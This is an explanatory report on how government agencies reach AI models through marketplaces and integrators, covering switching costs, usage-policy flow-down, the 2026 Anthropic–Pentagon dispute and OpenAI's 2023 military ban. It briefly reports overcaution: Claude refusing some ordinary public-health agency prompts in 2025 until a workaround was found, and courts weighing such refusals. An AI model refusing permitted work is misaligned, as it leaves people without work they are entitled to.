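# Multi-model platforms and defense integrators that make AI models interchangeable for government

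## How governments reach AI models through platforms

Government agencies often use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, through an intermediary rather than directly from the company that trained them. Some buy from a model marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers through one account. Some hire an integrator such as Palantir, a contractor that builds models into a larger system for its customer. Others run their own portals, such as GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened for unclassified work in December 2025. The user works in the platform owner's interface, and the model behind it is usually one of several.

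Offering several models through one interface raises the questions of whether replacing one with another takes almost no money or effort, and who decides what the models may do. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI set rules for the use of their models, but those rules must be applied through the servers and contracts of the other companies that supply the models to government analysts. The two answers affect each other, because a developer is less able to insist on conditions when its customer can quickly replace it. The US military tested both questions in practice in 2026, when it set out to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, after the company refused to drop two restrictions on its use.

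### The chain of suppliers

At its longest, the chain runs from developer to cloud host to integrator to government user. The developer trains the model and owns its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. To offer the model through a marketplace, the developer delivers a copy to the host. *Data protection*, a page of Bedrock documentation from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes how AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to these accounts, so it cannot see logs, prompts (the text users send in) or completions (the text the model sends back).

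The host holds the servers and the working copy of the weights. Bedrock logs the content of model calls only if the account holder turns logging on, and AWS states that neither it nor the developer can read those logs. If an integrator runs the account, the integrator is presumably the account holder.

The integrator provides most of what a user would recognize as the product. Palantir's *AIP architecture* lists the parts of AIP, the company's platform for connecting AI models to a customer's data. They include access to GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and open models such as Llama, along with data connections, permissions, a log of every action by a person or an AI agent, and tools for building user-facing applications. The government customer provides the data and the people. According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, the customer's administrators can also turn each family of models on or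 off, for everyone or for a single organization, although Palantir has to step in where legal, geographical or infrastructure limits rule a family out.

Suppose an analyst working in an AIP application asks for a summary of last week's reports about a harbor. The application checks which records the analyst has permission to see, fetches them, and combines them with instructions its builders wrote. Palantir sends the resulting prompt to a host such as Bedrock, where a copy of Claude produces an answer. The answer returns by the same route, AIP records the step, and the summary appears on the analyst's screen. None of this runs on Anthropic's machines. The host would also learn little, because according to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, hosts discard prompts and completions at once and none of their employees can read them.

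Anthropic can still influence this part of the route by setting conditions of access. For two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it requires human review of what customers do with them. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS stores prompts and completions for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review them, and that Anthropic receives none of the content. A customer who wants an exemption has to ask Anthropic. The list of models that Palantir supported in November 2026 includes Claude Opus 5.5 but no Fable model. Palantir gives no reason, though a 30-day retention rule would be hard to reconcile with its promise that hosts keep nothing.

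This documentation covers ordinary cloud services, and classified networks could work differently. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude on the Pentagon's systems. It treats as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see prompts, alter the model or shut it down after supplying it.

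### How a usage policy reaches the user

A usage policy is the part of a supplier's contract that forbids certain uses of its model. It binds only the parties who signed, as the procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a critique of the American habit of governing military AI through individual deals. When a developer sells to an integrator and the integrator sells to an agency, the agency has made no promise to the developer, so the developer's ban reaches the agency only if the integrator repeats it in its contract with the agency, a practice known as flow-down. If the integrator leaves it out, the developer can complain only to the integrator.

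Under the terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude, even though AWS runs the servers. Every customer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, which incorporate the usage policy and extend it to the customer's own users. The customer must also answer reasonable requests for information about its use, and Anthropic may suspend access if it believes that the customer or a user is breaking the rules. An agency with its own Bedrock account would therefore deal with Anthropic directly. If an integrator holds the account, the integrator is the customer and the agency is one of its users.

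A customer's administrator must accept the terms for a family of models before enabling it in Palantir's AIP. According to Palantir, these include the terms of the subprocessors, the outside companies that provide the models.

The usage terms that reach a government customer through a platform can differ from the public version. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, and *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted also permitted offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for excluding Anthropic, referred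 to the company's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", so by the Pentagon's own account, at least some of the relevant terms were in an agreement between Anthropic and that contractor. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years. But Tillipman observes that a direct agreement may not determine how the military uses a model in the field when the model arrives as part of an integrator's product.

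The restrictions on a model also depend on how an agency buys it. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman distinguishes several purchasing routes. An agency that buys AI as an ordinary commercial product starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy. An agency that orders from the catalog of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body, gets the terms GSA negotiated and generally cannot override them. "Other transaction" agreements fall outside the normal procurement rules and contain whatever terms the two sides agree on. The Pentagon used that route in 2025 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two agencies can therefore use the same model under quite different restrictions, and an analyst could not tell from the screen which ones apply.

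### Contract, training and technical power

A developer or platform owner can limit what a model does through contract terms, behavior trained into the model, and technical power to monitor, change or cut off the service. Different parties end up controlling these limits, but they are easy to confuse because a refusal looks the same to the user whatever caused it.

Contract terms are slow to enforce. Tillipman explains that in an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute typically has to keep performing and seek a remedy afterwards, usually money. The resolution may come months or years after the contested use. Terminating the contract withdraws the technology altogether but does nothing about a use that has already happened. A developer that cannot see prompts will also learn of a breach only if the customer, the integrator or a journalist reports it. Even the right to suspend a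 Bedrock customer presumably depends on AWS to carry out the suspension, since Anthropic cannot enter the accounts where the model runs.

Trained behavior does not depend on such cooperation, because it lies in the weights and is present in every copy, whoever owns the servers. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling on the exclusion of Claude, the majority of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Anthropic trains the model not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution" of general principles. This control operates at the moment of use, but it is blunt. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic, its partners and the government found a workaround. Once the developer has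 delivered a model, it cannot adjust the training remotely, so it has to train a replacement and persuade the customer to install it.

The two courts drew different conclusions from trained restrictions. The D.C. Circuit majority counted past refusals among the reasons the Pentagon could doubt that Claude would perform as needed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it goes into operation, and that the government never explained in its file why such tests would miss a hidden bias. Testing lets the customer check trained behavior, but only in situations the testers thought of.

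Whoever runs the service holds the technical power. Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security users, comes with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. OpenAI says it kept more control in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon because the models run only in the cloud and the company operates its own "safety stack" of classifiers, programs that check how people are using the model. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, on paper. The published terms do not settle what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful use that the Pentagon wants.

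Platform owners have their own technical controls. AWS's servers return an error when a customer's settings do not meet a model's conditions, and an AIP administrator can remove a family of models from an organization. An intermediary therefore takes some control away from the developer. How much depends on who monitors use and who can turn the model off, and the intermediary may take almost no control over the model's trained behavior.

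### The four parts of switching cost

Switching cost is everything a user spends or loses in replacing one model with another. It has four parts: connection, behavior, approval and people.

Connection is the programming interface, the format in which software sends a request to a model and reads the answer. Platforms reduce this part the most. Palantir calls AIP "model-agnostic" and offers many models through more than one host, so switching models or hosts can be as simple as choosing another entry from a list. Small incompatibilities remain. For instance, the version of Grok 4.6 that AIP reaches through Bedrock cannot be held to a fixed output format, which other software often relies on to read a model's answers. An application that needs this feature would have to do without Grok or change its code.

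Behavior covers the prompts, workflows and tests that people have tuned to one model. Another model may accept the same request but give a longer answer, order it differently, or refuse where the old model complied. Palantir warns administrators that disabling a family of models will break the workflows that depend on it. Its AIP platform includes a tool for comparing models on the same test cases, which makes these problems easier to find, but someone still has to write the cases and fix what fails. Users face the same work on a smaller scale when a developer retires a model and they have to move to the next one.

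Approval means security clearance for the new model. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level. According to the *Platform Guide*, a handbook on Palantir's government services, level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for unclassified data from national security systems, and level 6 for information classified as Secret. Clearance applies to a particular model on a particular host. In November 2026 Palantir offered GPT-5.6 Terra at levels 4 and 5 through both Microsoft's Azure cloud and Bedrock, while it described the newer GPT-6 Luna as available to commercial customers. Google's Gemma 4 was available at level 4 through Bedrock to defense contractors, but not to the Pentagon itself. The developer may need clearance too. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before allowing it to support Top Secret work. A platform's shared interface can make it easy to switch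 among cleared models, but it saves very little work when a model still needs clearance.

The fourth part, people, consists of habits and skills, such as knowing which questions a model handles well and when to distrust it. It is the hardest part to measure, and its effects tend to be mixed with those of the others in the evidence. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. That dependence could reflect the commanders' habits, the software around the model, or the lack of an approved alternative.

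The first reactions to the February 2026 order against Anthropic suggest that the work of replacing a model can differ greatly between users. GSA told agencies that its shared AI portal, USAi, would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, while the military got six months to stop using them. Removing a model from a chat menu is quick, but that is little indication of how much work it would take to rebuild a system whose workflows call on a particular model all day.

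### The 2026 dispute in dates

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo requiring Pentagon AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 26, Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and offered to help the military switch to another provider if it wished. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3. This legal finding lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. *Where things stand with the Department of War*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, confirms that the letter arrived on March 4. The U.S. District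 Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the measures on March 26, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear that case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

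## Commercial model marketplaces: Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Replacing Claude should be easiest on a commercial marketplace, which sells competing models in one catalogue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run one as part of their cloud business: Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry (part of Azure), and Google's is Model Garden. All three advertise a wide choice of models, but they offer fewer in the separate data centers they keep for government customers, and moving an application to another model takes more work than the advertising suggests.

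### One account and a shared request format

An agency that rents servers from a cloud company already has an account, a contract, a monthly bill and security approval for the service. A marketplace adds models to that arrangement. When Claude became generally available in the commercial version of Foundry in June 2026, customers could use it with their existing Azure sign-in, billing, networking and data controls, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). OpenAI likewise directs customers who use its models on Bedrock to their AWS account for access, quotas and billing. AWS gives the example of a military system in which one model sorts sensor data, a second writes threat assessments and a third writes software patches. All three run inside the same security boundary, and the customer does not have to buy from a new supplier.

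To use a model, the agency's software sends a request containing text, settings and the model's identifier. AWS's *Regional availability* lists, for example, "anthropic.claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022-v2:0", which gives the developer, model, date and version. Adding "us." to the front lets Bedrock send the request to any suitable data center in the United States. In the simplest case, a programmer can switch models by changing only the identifier.

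The edit is enough only if the new model accepts the rest of the request, so Bedrock offers a common request format called Converse. AWS's *Inference using Converse API* says a programmer can write code once and use it with every Bedrock model that handles messages. Any settings specific to one model go in a separate part of the request.

AWS's *API compatibility* describes four families of formats, including Converse. The Invoke family gives programmers more control over the request, but the details then depend on the model. The other two copy the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use on their own services, so customers can bring existing software to Bedrock with few changes. This makes it easier to change hosts, but it is less helpful to an agency that wants to switch to another developer's models, because software written in Anthropic's format may need its requests rewritten before it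 can use a GPT model.

Support for these formats also varies. Bedrock has two endpoints, the network addresses to which software sends requests, and a model may accept a format at only one of them. OpenAI's open-weight models, for example, accept Converse at the main endpoint but OpenAI's newer Responses format only at the second. Even there, Bedrock supports only some of the Responses features that OpenAI's own service offers.

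Google puts the names of the developer and the model in the request's web address. In Google Cloud's Claude example, the request's content follows Anthropic's format and includes a field for the Anthropic version. To send the same request to Gemini, a programmer would have to change both the address and the content, but the account, permissions and billing arrangements would stay the same.

### What the government regions offer

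A government region is a group of data centers that a cloud company keeps separate from its commercial service. Amazon's version, AWS GovCloud, has two regions, which US citizens operate on US soil. AWS lists models there from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, a wider selection than Microsoft or Google offers. The selection grew quickly in 2026. *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (AWSInsider, 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 arrived in July. Models from OpenAI and xAI followed in August.

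AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* confirms that each model needs its own security authorization, so not every agency may use every model in the catalogue. Legal restrictions are separate from these authorizations. AWS added the two Claude models to GovCloud while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems. The models still had potential customers because GovCloud also serves contractors and other organizations with regulated data.

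Azure Government offers far less choice between developers. Microsoft's documentation lists only OpenAI models there, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Microsoft added three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on September 9, 2026, according to its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Microsoft's commercial catalogue also includes Claude and models from Cohere, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI. An agency that has built its application in Azure Government can therefore switch between OpenAI's models, but to replace OpenAI it would probably need a second cloud company. It would then lose most of the convenience of having one account and one security boundary.

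Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed on September 24, 2026, lists eight Gemini models and thirteen Claude models in its table of built-in models for government security standards. Customers can also deploy other models themselves from a catalogue of more than 200. Google maintains the security authorization for the underlying servers, but the agency is responsible for validating the compliance of the models it deploys itself. An agency without the staff for that work can choose only between Google's and Anthropic's models.

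### An illustrative example: moving an application from Claude to GPT

The agency and the test results in this example are invented, but the technical obstacles come from the cloud companies' documentation.

Suppose an agency runs an application on Bedrock that helps its staff process benefit claims. The application has 40 prompts, each for one task, such as classifying a letter or summarizing a medical record. Two tool connections let the model look up a claimant's record and enter a draft decision in the case system. The agency also has a test set of 400 past cases, ten for each prompt, with answers that experienced staff have approved. The application uses Claude through the Converse format, and the agency wants to move it to a GPT model.

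| Part of the application | Effect of changing the identifier | Work for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Account and bill | None | Permission to call the new model |
| Request code | Works if the new model accepts Converse | None, or a translation layer |
| Settings | The new model may ignore some | Choose and test new ones |
| 40 prompts | They still run, but answers may differ | Rewrite the ones that fail |
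| Two tool connections | The links remain, but the model may use them differently | Adjust the tool descriptions and retest |
| 400 test cases | They remain usable | Run them all and review the failures |

AWS ran into the problem with request code when it added GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to one of its own document-processing applications. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.x Models* explains that neither model accepted the Converse API, which the application used for its other models, so AWS's programmers wrote a translation layer. When a model identifier begins with "openai.gpt-5", the layer sends the request to Bedrock's second endpoint in OpenAI's format and converts the answer back into the form the rest of the application expects.

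With that layer in place, seven functions worked with the GPT models, including classification, summarization and standard data extraction from documents. Three others did not work. One, an extraction method that uses an AI agent, relied on software that needed Converse. The other two, which work out document types and policy rules from sample files, sent whole PDFs to the model, but OpenAI's format on Bedrock accepted only text and images. AWS advised customers to keep using Claude or Amazon's Nova for these functions. If the agency's claims application also sends whole PDFs, its programmers would have to turn each page into an image or extract the text first.

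Some settings also do not carry over. Claude and many other models have a temperature setting, which controls how random their answers are, and an agency might keep it low to make answers more consistent. Temperature had no effect on the GPT models in AWS's application. They had a "reasoning effort" setting instead, but it controls how much work the model does before answering, not how random the answer is. They also lacked prompt caching, which makes it cheaper to send the same long instructions repeatedly, and its absence could noticeably change the bill for an agency with 40 prompts in daily use.

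Choosing a model can also move a customer's data to another region. GPT-5.5 was available in only one commercial region. When a customer selected a model that its own region lacked, AWS's application sent the request to a region that had it and logged a warning that data was moving between regions. A customer that needed its data to stay in one place had to lock the region in the settings.

Several of these limits did not last. By late August 2026, customers could reach GPT-5.6 Terra through AWS's main endpoint, and GPT-5.6 supported prompt caching, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). On August 28, AWS (2026) announced that Grok 4.6 was available in GovCloud with support for Converse. The work of connecting a new model can therefore shrink considerably within months, but an agency that must adopt a model the week it appears may still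 have to do all of it.

The two tool connections are easier to keep than they once were. Many applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, so the agency might not have to rebuild the link to its database. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of the costs of AI agents, argues that MCP reduces switching costs but that the applications around it still use provider-specific methods for model selection and sign-in. It adds that stored memory and hosted search indexes make leaving a provider more expensive.

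For example, many applications find relevant passages by converting documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text. The agency could keep its search index of these embeddings if it changed only the model that writes the answers, but replacing the embedding model would require processing every document again. Microsoft warns that this applies even to a move from one OpenAI embedding model to another.

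The new model may use the tools differently even if the link to the database still works. The application describes each tool to the model, which determines when to use it and what to enter. A GPT model might look up a record that Claude would not, or leave a field blank in a draft decision. The agency would want to test the connection for draft decisions more thoroughly, because a mistake there puts wrong information in a case file.

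Adapting the prompts takes the most patience. Suppose Claude passed 380 of the 400 test cases and the GPT model passed 360. That net loss of 20 could consist of 35 new failures and 15 new passes. Staff have to review the 35 failures one by one. In some, the answer will be correct but differ in wording or layout from the approved one, so the fault is in the test. The others need a better prompt. If the failures come from 12 prompts, the agency rewrites up to 12 and reruns at least those tests. The other 28 prompts may need no changes, but the agency has to test them to find out.

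AWS tells government customers that they can reach all its models by changing one endpoint address, and that this makes migration "frictionless". This is fair for the first row of the table and sometimes for the second, but AWS's own document-processing application shows how much migration work can remain.

Agencies would have to do some of this work even if they never changed developers. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4o to retire from Azure Government on October 1, 2026, and suggested GPT-4.1 as its replacement. Reasoning was off by default in GPT-5.1, so customers who moved from one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models might have to change their code to turn it on. Claude models also differ from one another. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, an application can give several of them new system instructions mid-conversation, but not Claude Sonnet 5. An agency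 that keeps a good test set for such upgrades has already done part of the work of changing developers, while an agency without tests would have to write them first.

### How commercial customers choose between models

OpenRouter is a commercial service that offers hundreds of models through one format. Its customers can switch models with little technical effort and can name a fallback in case their first choice is unavailable, so researchers can use the service to study what customers do when switching is easy. If customers still stay with one model, the reason is probably something other than the difficulty of connecting to another.

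*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily figures for 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025. Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, looked at how the use of competing models changed after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released two Gemini models, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Customers took up all three quickly, and use levelled off within a few weeks.

The effects on competitors were less uniform. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as customers moved to its successor, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously fall. Use of the two Gemini models grew without a visible loss for any model in the comparison. If customers had considered all these models interchangeable, a better or cheaper new model should have taken business from several of them. Fradkin concludes that customers see real differences between models and prefer different ones for different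 purposes.

Price and test scores did not explain the preferences well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a coding benchmark, with 72.9% against 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning. Yet Claude remained more popular. Fradkin suggests that it may have had qualities the benchmark missed, a stronger brand or better integration with coding tools, but the data cannot separate these explanations. The reason matters for switching costs, because a customer whose tools were built around Claude would need much more work to leave than one that simply preferred it.

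The study compares use before and after each release, so other events at the same time, such as a large new application joining OpenRouter, could also distort the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared in a free version with usage limits, which makes its early effect on competitors hard to judge.

Fradkin also found that four popular applications, two for programming and two for chat, each used a mix of models. Individual customers may not have switched between models, since an application has many users and each may have a favorite. A later paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure to study firms. The share of firms using several models had risen, but most firms still concentrated their use on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than lasting reliance on several models.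 If so, access to a marketplace would not by itself give an agency a tested alternative.

Evidence on price supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found little correlation between a model's price and how much people use it. Expensive models may be better, so this comparison cannot show how customers would react if one model changed its price. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimates of that reaction are short-run elasticities just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut goes with an increase in use of slightly more than 10%.

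More recent figures suggest that customers' choices can change substantially within about a year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers accounted for 23% of traffic.

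The two shares are not quite comparable, because the first covers all closed models and the second only those of four companies. Use of those four companies' models also kept rising in absolute terms, so much of the shift may have come from new work that started on open models rather than from customers moving existing applications. Building a new application on a cheap model avoids nearly all the rewriting and retesting in the claims example, so a falling share for closed models is little evidence of how hard it is to replace one already in use.

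Government users differ from OpenRouter's customers in ways that mostly make switching harder. Fradkin notes that OpenRouter's traffic came disproportionately from programming tools and applications for chatting with fictional characters. OpenRouter's customers can try a model soon after release, while an agency must wait for clearance and has fewer models to choose from. The person who uses a model in an agency often did not select it. The Azure data are probably closer to government use because they include firms that buy models through a large cloud company, but those firms do not need military clearance either.

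One difference works in the opposite direction. OpenRouter's customers switch models when they expect to benefit, so the data record voluntary switching. An agency ordered to stop using a model has to switch even if the replacement is worse, as parts of the US military had to in 2026. Commercial customers' reluctance to leave Claude shows that they valued it, but not how much they would have lost without it.

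### Whose terms apply on a marketplace

A customer that uses a third-party model on a marketplace has to consider the rules of both the host and the developer. The host's acceptable use policy covers everything the customer does on the host's cloud, including using models. The developer may also have a contract with the customer, depending on who sells the model.

Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, and its terms apply directly to the account holder. AWS sends customers to the same legal page on third-party models for the license and terms of use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers therefore get a single bill, but the terms depend on the model's developer. An agency that switches from a Claude model to a GPT model by changing the identifier also has to follow a different developer's rules, which may require as much legal review as technical review.

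Microsoft divides its catalogue into models that it sells itself and models from partners. It bills customers for the first group through their Azure subscription, supports those models and covers them with its own service guarantees. All the OpenAI models in Azure Government belong to this group. An agency that uses them is buying from Microsoft, so OpenAI's restrictions would presumably apply to the agency only if Microsoft's contract passed them on. The Pentagon's early access to OpenAI's models came through Azure, at a time when OpenAI's own policy banned military use.

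Google treats Claude as a partner model. Someone with a special purchasing permission has to enable it in the catalogue before anyone in an organization can use it. Gemini is simpler because Google trains the model, runs the servers and writes the terms itself. Amazon does the same for its Nova models on Bedrock.

The marketplaces differ less in who can access prompts and responses. AWS promises, including in GovCloud, that neither its own staff nor the model's developer can read them while the model is processing them. Google Cloud promises not to share them with third parties, even when customers use partner models. Google's promise is narrower because it keeps the content from Anthropic but does not rule out access by Google itself.

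The right to suspend a customer also depends on the marketplace. Anthropic has that right on Bedrock but needs AWS to carry out the suspension. OpenAI is not the seller in Azure Government, so Microsoft would presumably decide whether to suspend an agency. A developer therefore has a stronger legal position on Bedrock than when Microsoft resells its models, although the developer doesn't run the servers in either case. Google lets an organization's administrators publish a list of permitted models and block the rest, much as Palantir's AIP does.

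### Open-weight models as substitutes

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot switch off copies that others already have. In April 2026, AWS added two of OpenAI's open-weight models and several from NVIDIA to GovCloud, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An agency can also run such a model on its own servers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* estimates that the hardware for a moderate-sized model (70 billion parameters) costs about $15,000 a month. The study argues that open-weight models affect the market mainly as a credible alternative, even when customers do not switch to them. To switch, an agency would still have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and get clearance, and it might have to accept a weaker model. US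 agencies also have fewer open-weight models to choose from than OpenRouter's customers do. DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese developers, are popular on OpenRouter, but AWS names neither in its list for GovCloud.

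## OpenAI's military ban and the Pentagon's access through Microsoft

In 2023, the Pentagon could get OpenAI's models from Microsoft even though OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. Microsoft sold the models to government customers under its own terms. This is an early example of how a developer's rule may not apply when another company sells its model. Nobody replaced one model with another, so the episode is evidence about control over use but provides almost no evidence about switching costs.

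### The ban and the Microsoft service

OpenAI listed "military and warfare" and weapons development as examples of activity with a "high risk of physical harm", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The company separately prohibited high-risk government decision-making. If a customer broke these rules, OpenAI could ask it to change its product and, after repeated or serious violations, suspend or close its account.

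OpenAI declined to discuss how it would enforce the ban against the military. In March 2023, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the armed forces and spy agencies, spoke publicly about using technology like ChatGPT. *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that when The Intercept asked what OpenAI would do in that case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

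A month after that article, on June 7, 2023, Microsoft announced that government agencies could use GPT-4 and GPT-3 through Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* (2023), the models ran in Microsoft's commercial data centers. An agency kept its application and data in Azure Government and sent only its queries across Microsoft's private network.

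The agency first had to apply to Microsoft for access. It could then apply to change the content filters and turn off the logging of prompts and answers. Microsoft recommended that government customers submit this second application so that no record of their queries would remain in the commercial cloud.

Microsoft therefore decided which agencies could use the models, with which filters, and whether to keep a record. Its announcement describes no role for OpenAI in these decisions. When logging was off, OpenAI would have had little to inspect even if it had wanted to enforce its ban. OpenAI had more influence before a model's release, because it and Microsoft jointly defined the capability levels that would trigger a review, but those reviews concerned what the model could do rather than who would use it.

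### What WIRED reported in 2026

In March 2026, days after OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, WIRED reported that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023, while OpenAI's military ban was in force. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms of service, and said it was not approved for top secret work until 2025. The spokesperson did not confirm the experiments or say when the Pentagon gained access.

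News coverage from 2023 makes the experiments more credible. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023), an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon body that collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center planned to experiment with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's new service. The plan was public seven months before OpenAI dropped the ban.

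None of this is evidence that the military used the models in operations in 2023. An experiment at a research library might consist of asking GPT-4 to summarize technical papers. Microsoft's setup instructions also listed separate government authorizations for testing and operating a system, so permission for a trial did not include permission for routine use.

The government's approval dates also suggest that early use of the service was limited. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates approval for unclassified work at Impact Levels 4 and 5 to September 2024. Approval for secret data followed in February 2025, and approval for top secret work also came early that year. DefenseScoop reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in its isolated top secret cloud by May 2024, so the model was in place for more than half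 a year before it had clearance. In 2023, agencies could therefore use the service only for trials and any less sensitive work they had individually authorized.

Microsoft was already proposing uses much closer to combat. In October 2023, one of its employees gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. On one slide, the employee suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and direct troops, artillery and air strikes. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) suggests that these pictures could have helped military software recognize targets. Microsoft said it had pitched the idea but had not begun the work. OpenAI, which also presented at the seminar, said it was not involved in Microsoft's presentation.

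### Whether the ban covered Microsoft's customers

OpenAI's ordinary business customers accepted the ban by contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated August of that year, incorporate the usage policies into the agreement between OpenAI and the customer. The customer promises not to let its own users break those policies, and OpenAI may suspend access after repeated or material violations.

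The same terms forbid customers from reselling access to their accounts. Since Microsoft was selling access to OpenAI's models, it must have had a separate license. The Pentagon's contract was with Microsoft, so OpenAI's ban would have applied to the Pentagon only if Microsoft had included it in its own terms.

Microsoft told The Intercept in 2024 that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract, and its statement to WIRED two years later was consistent with this. A July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* has no general ban on military use, but it limits customers to the uses they registered with Microsoft. It also forbids facial recognition by state and local police in the United States and requires human oversight of decisions that could injure someone. The 2023 rules may have differed in detail.

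Some OpenAI employees did not know whether the company's military ban extended to Microsoft, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*, another account of WIRED's report.

Gizmodo's headline calls the Microsoft route a "workaround", which implies that the Pentagon evaded the ban. There is a case for this view. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", and a Pentagon employee who sent a question to GPT-4 was using an OpenAI model, whichever company billed for it. When The Intercept asked about the DALL-E slide, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that OpenAI's policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. That answer would have been largely irrelevant if only Microsoft's rules applied.

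However, the Pentagon had promised OpenAI nothing, so the ban did not bind it and it could not have evaded the ban. Microsoft may have promised OpenAI that it would pass the ban on. If it made that promise and did not keep it, Microsoft broke its agreement with OpenAI. Otherwise, nobody broke an agreement.

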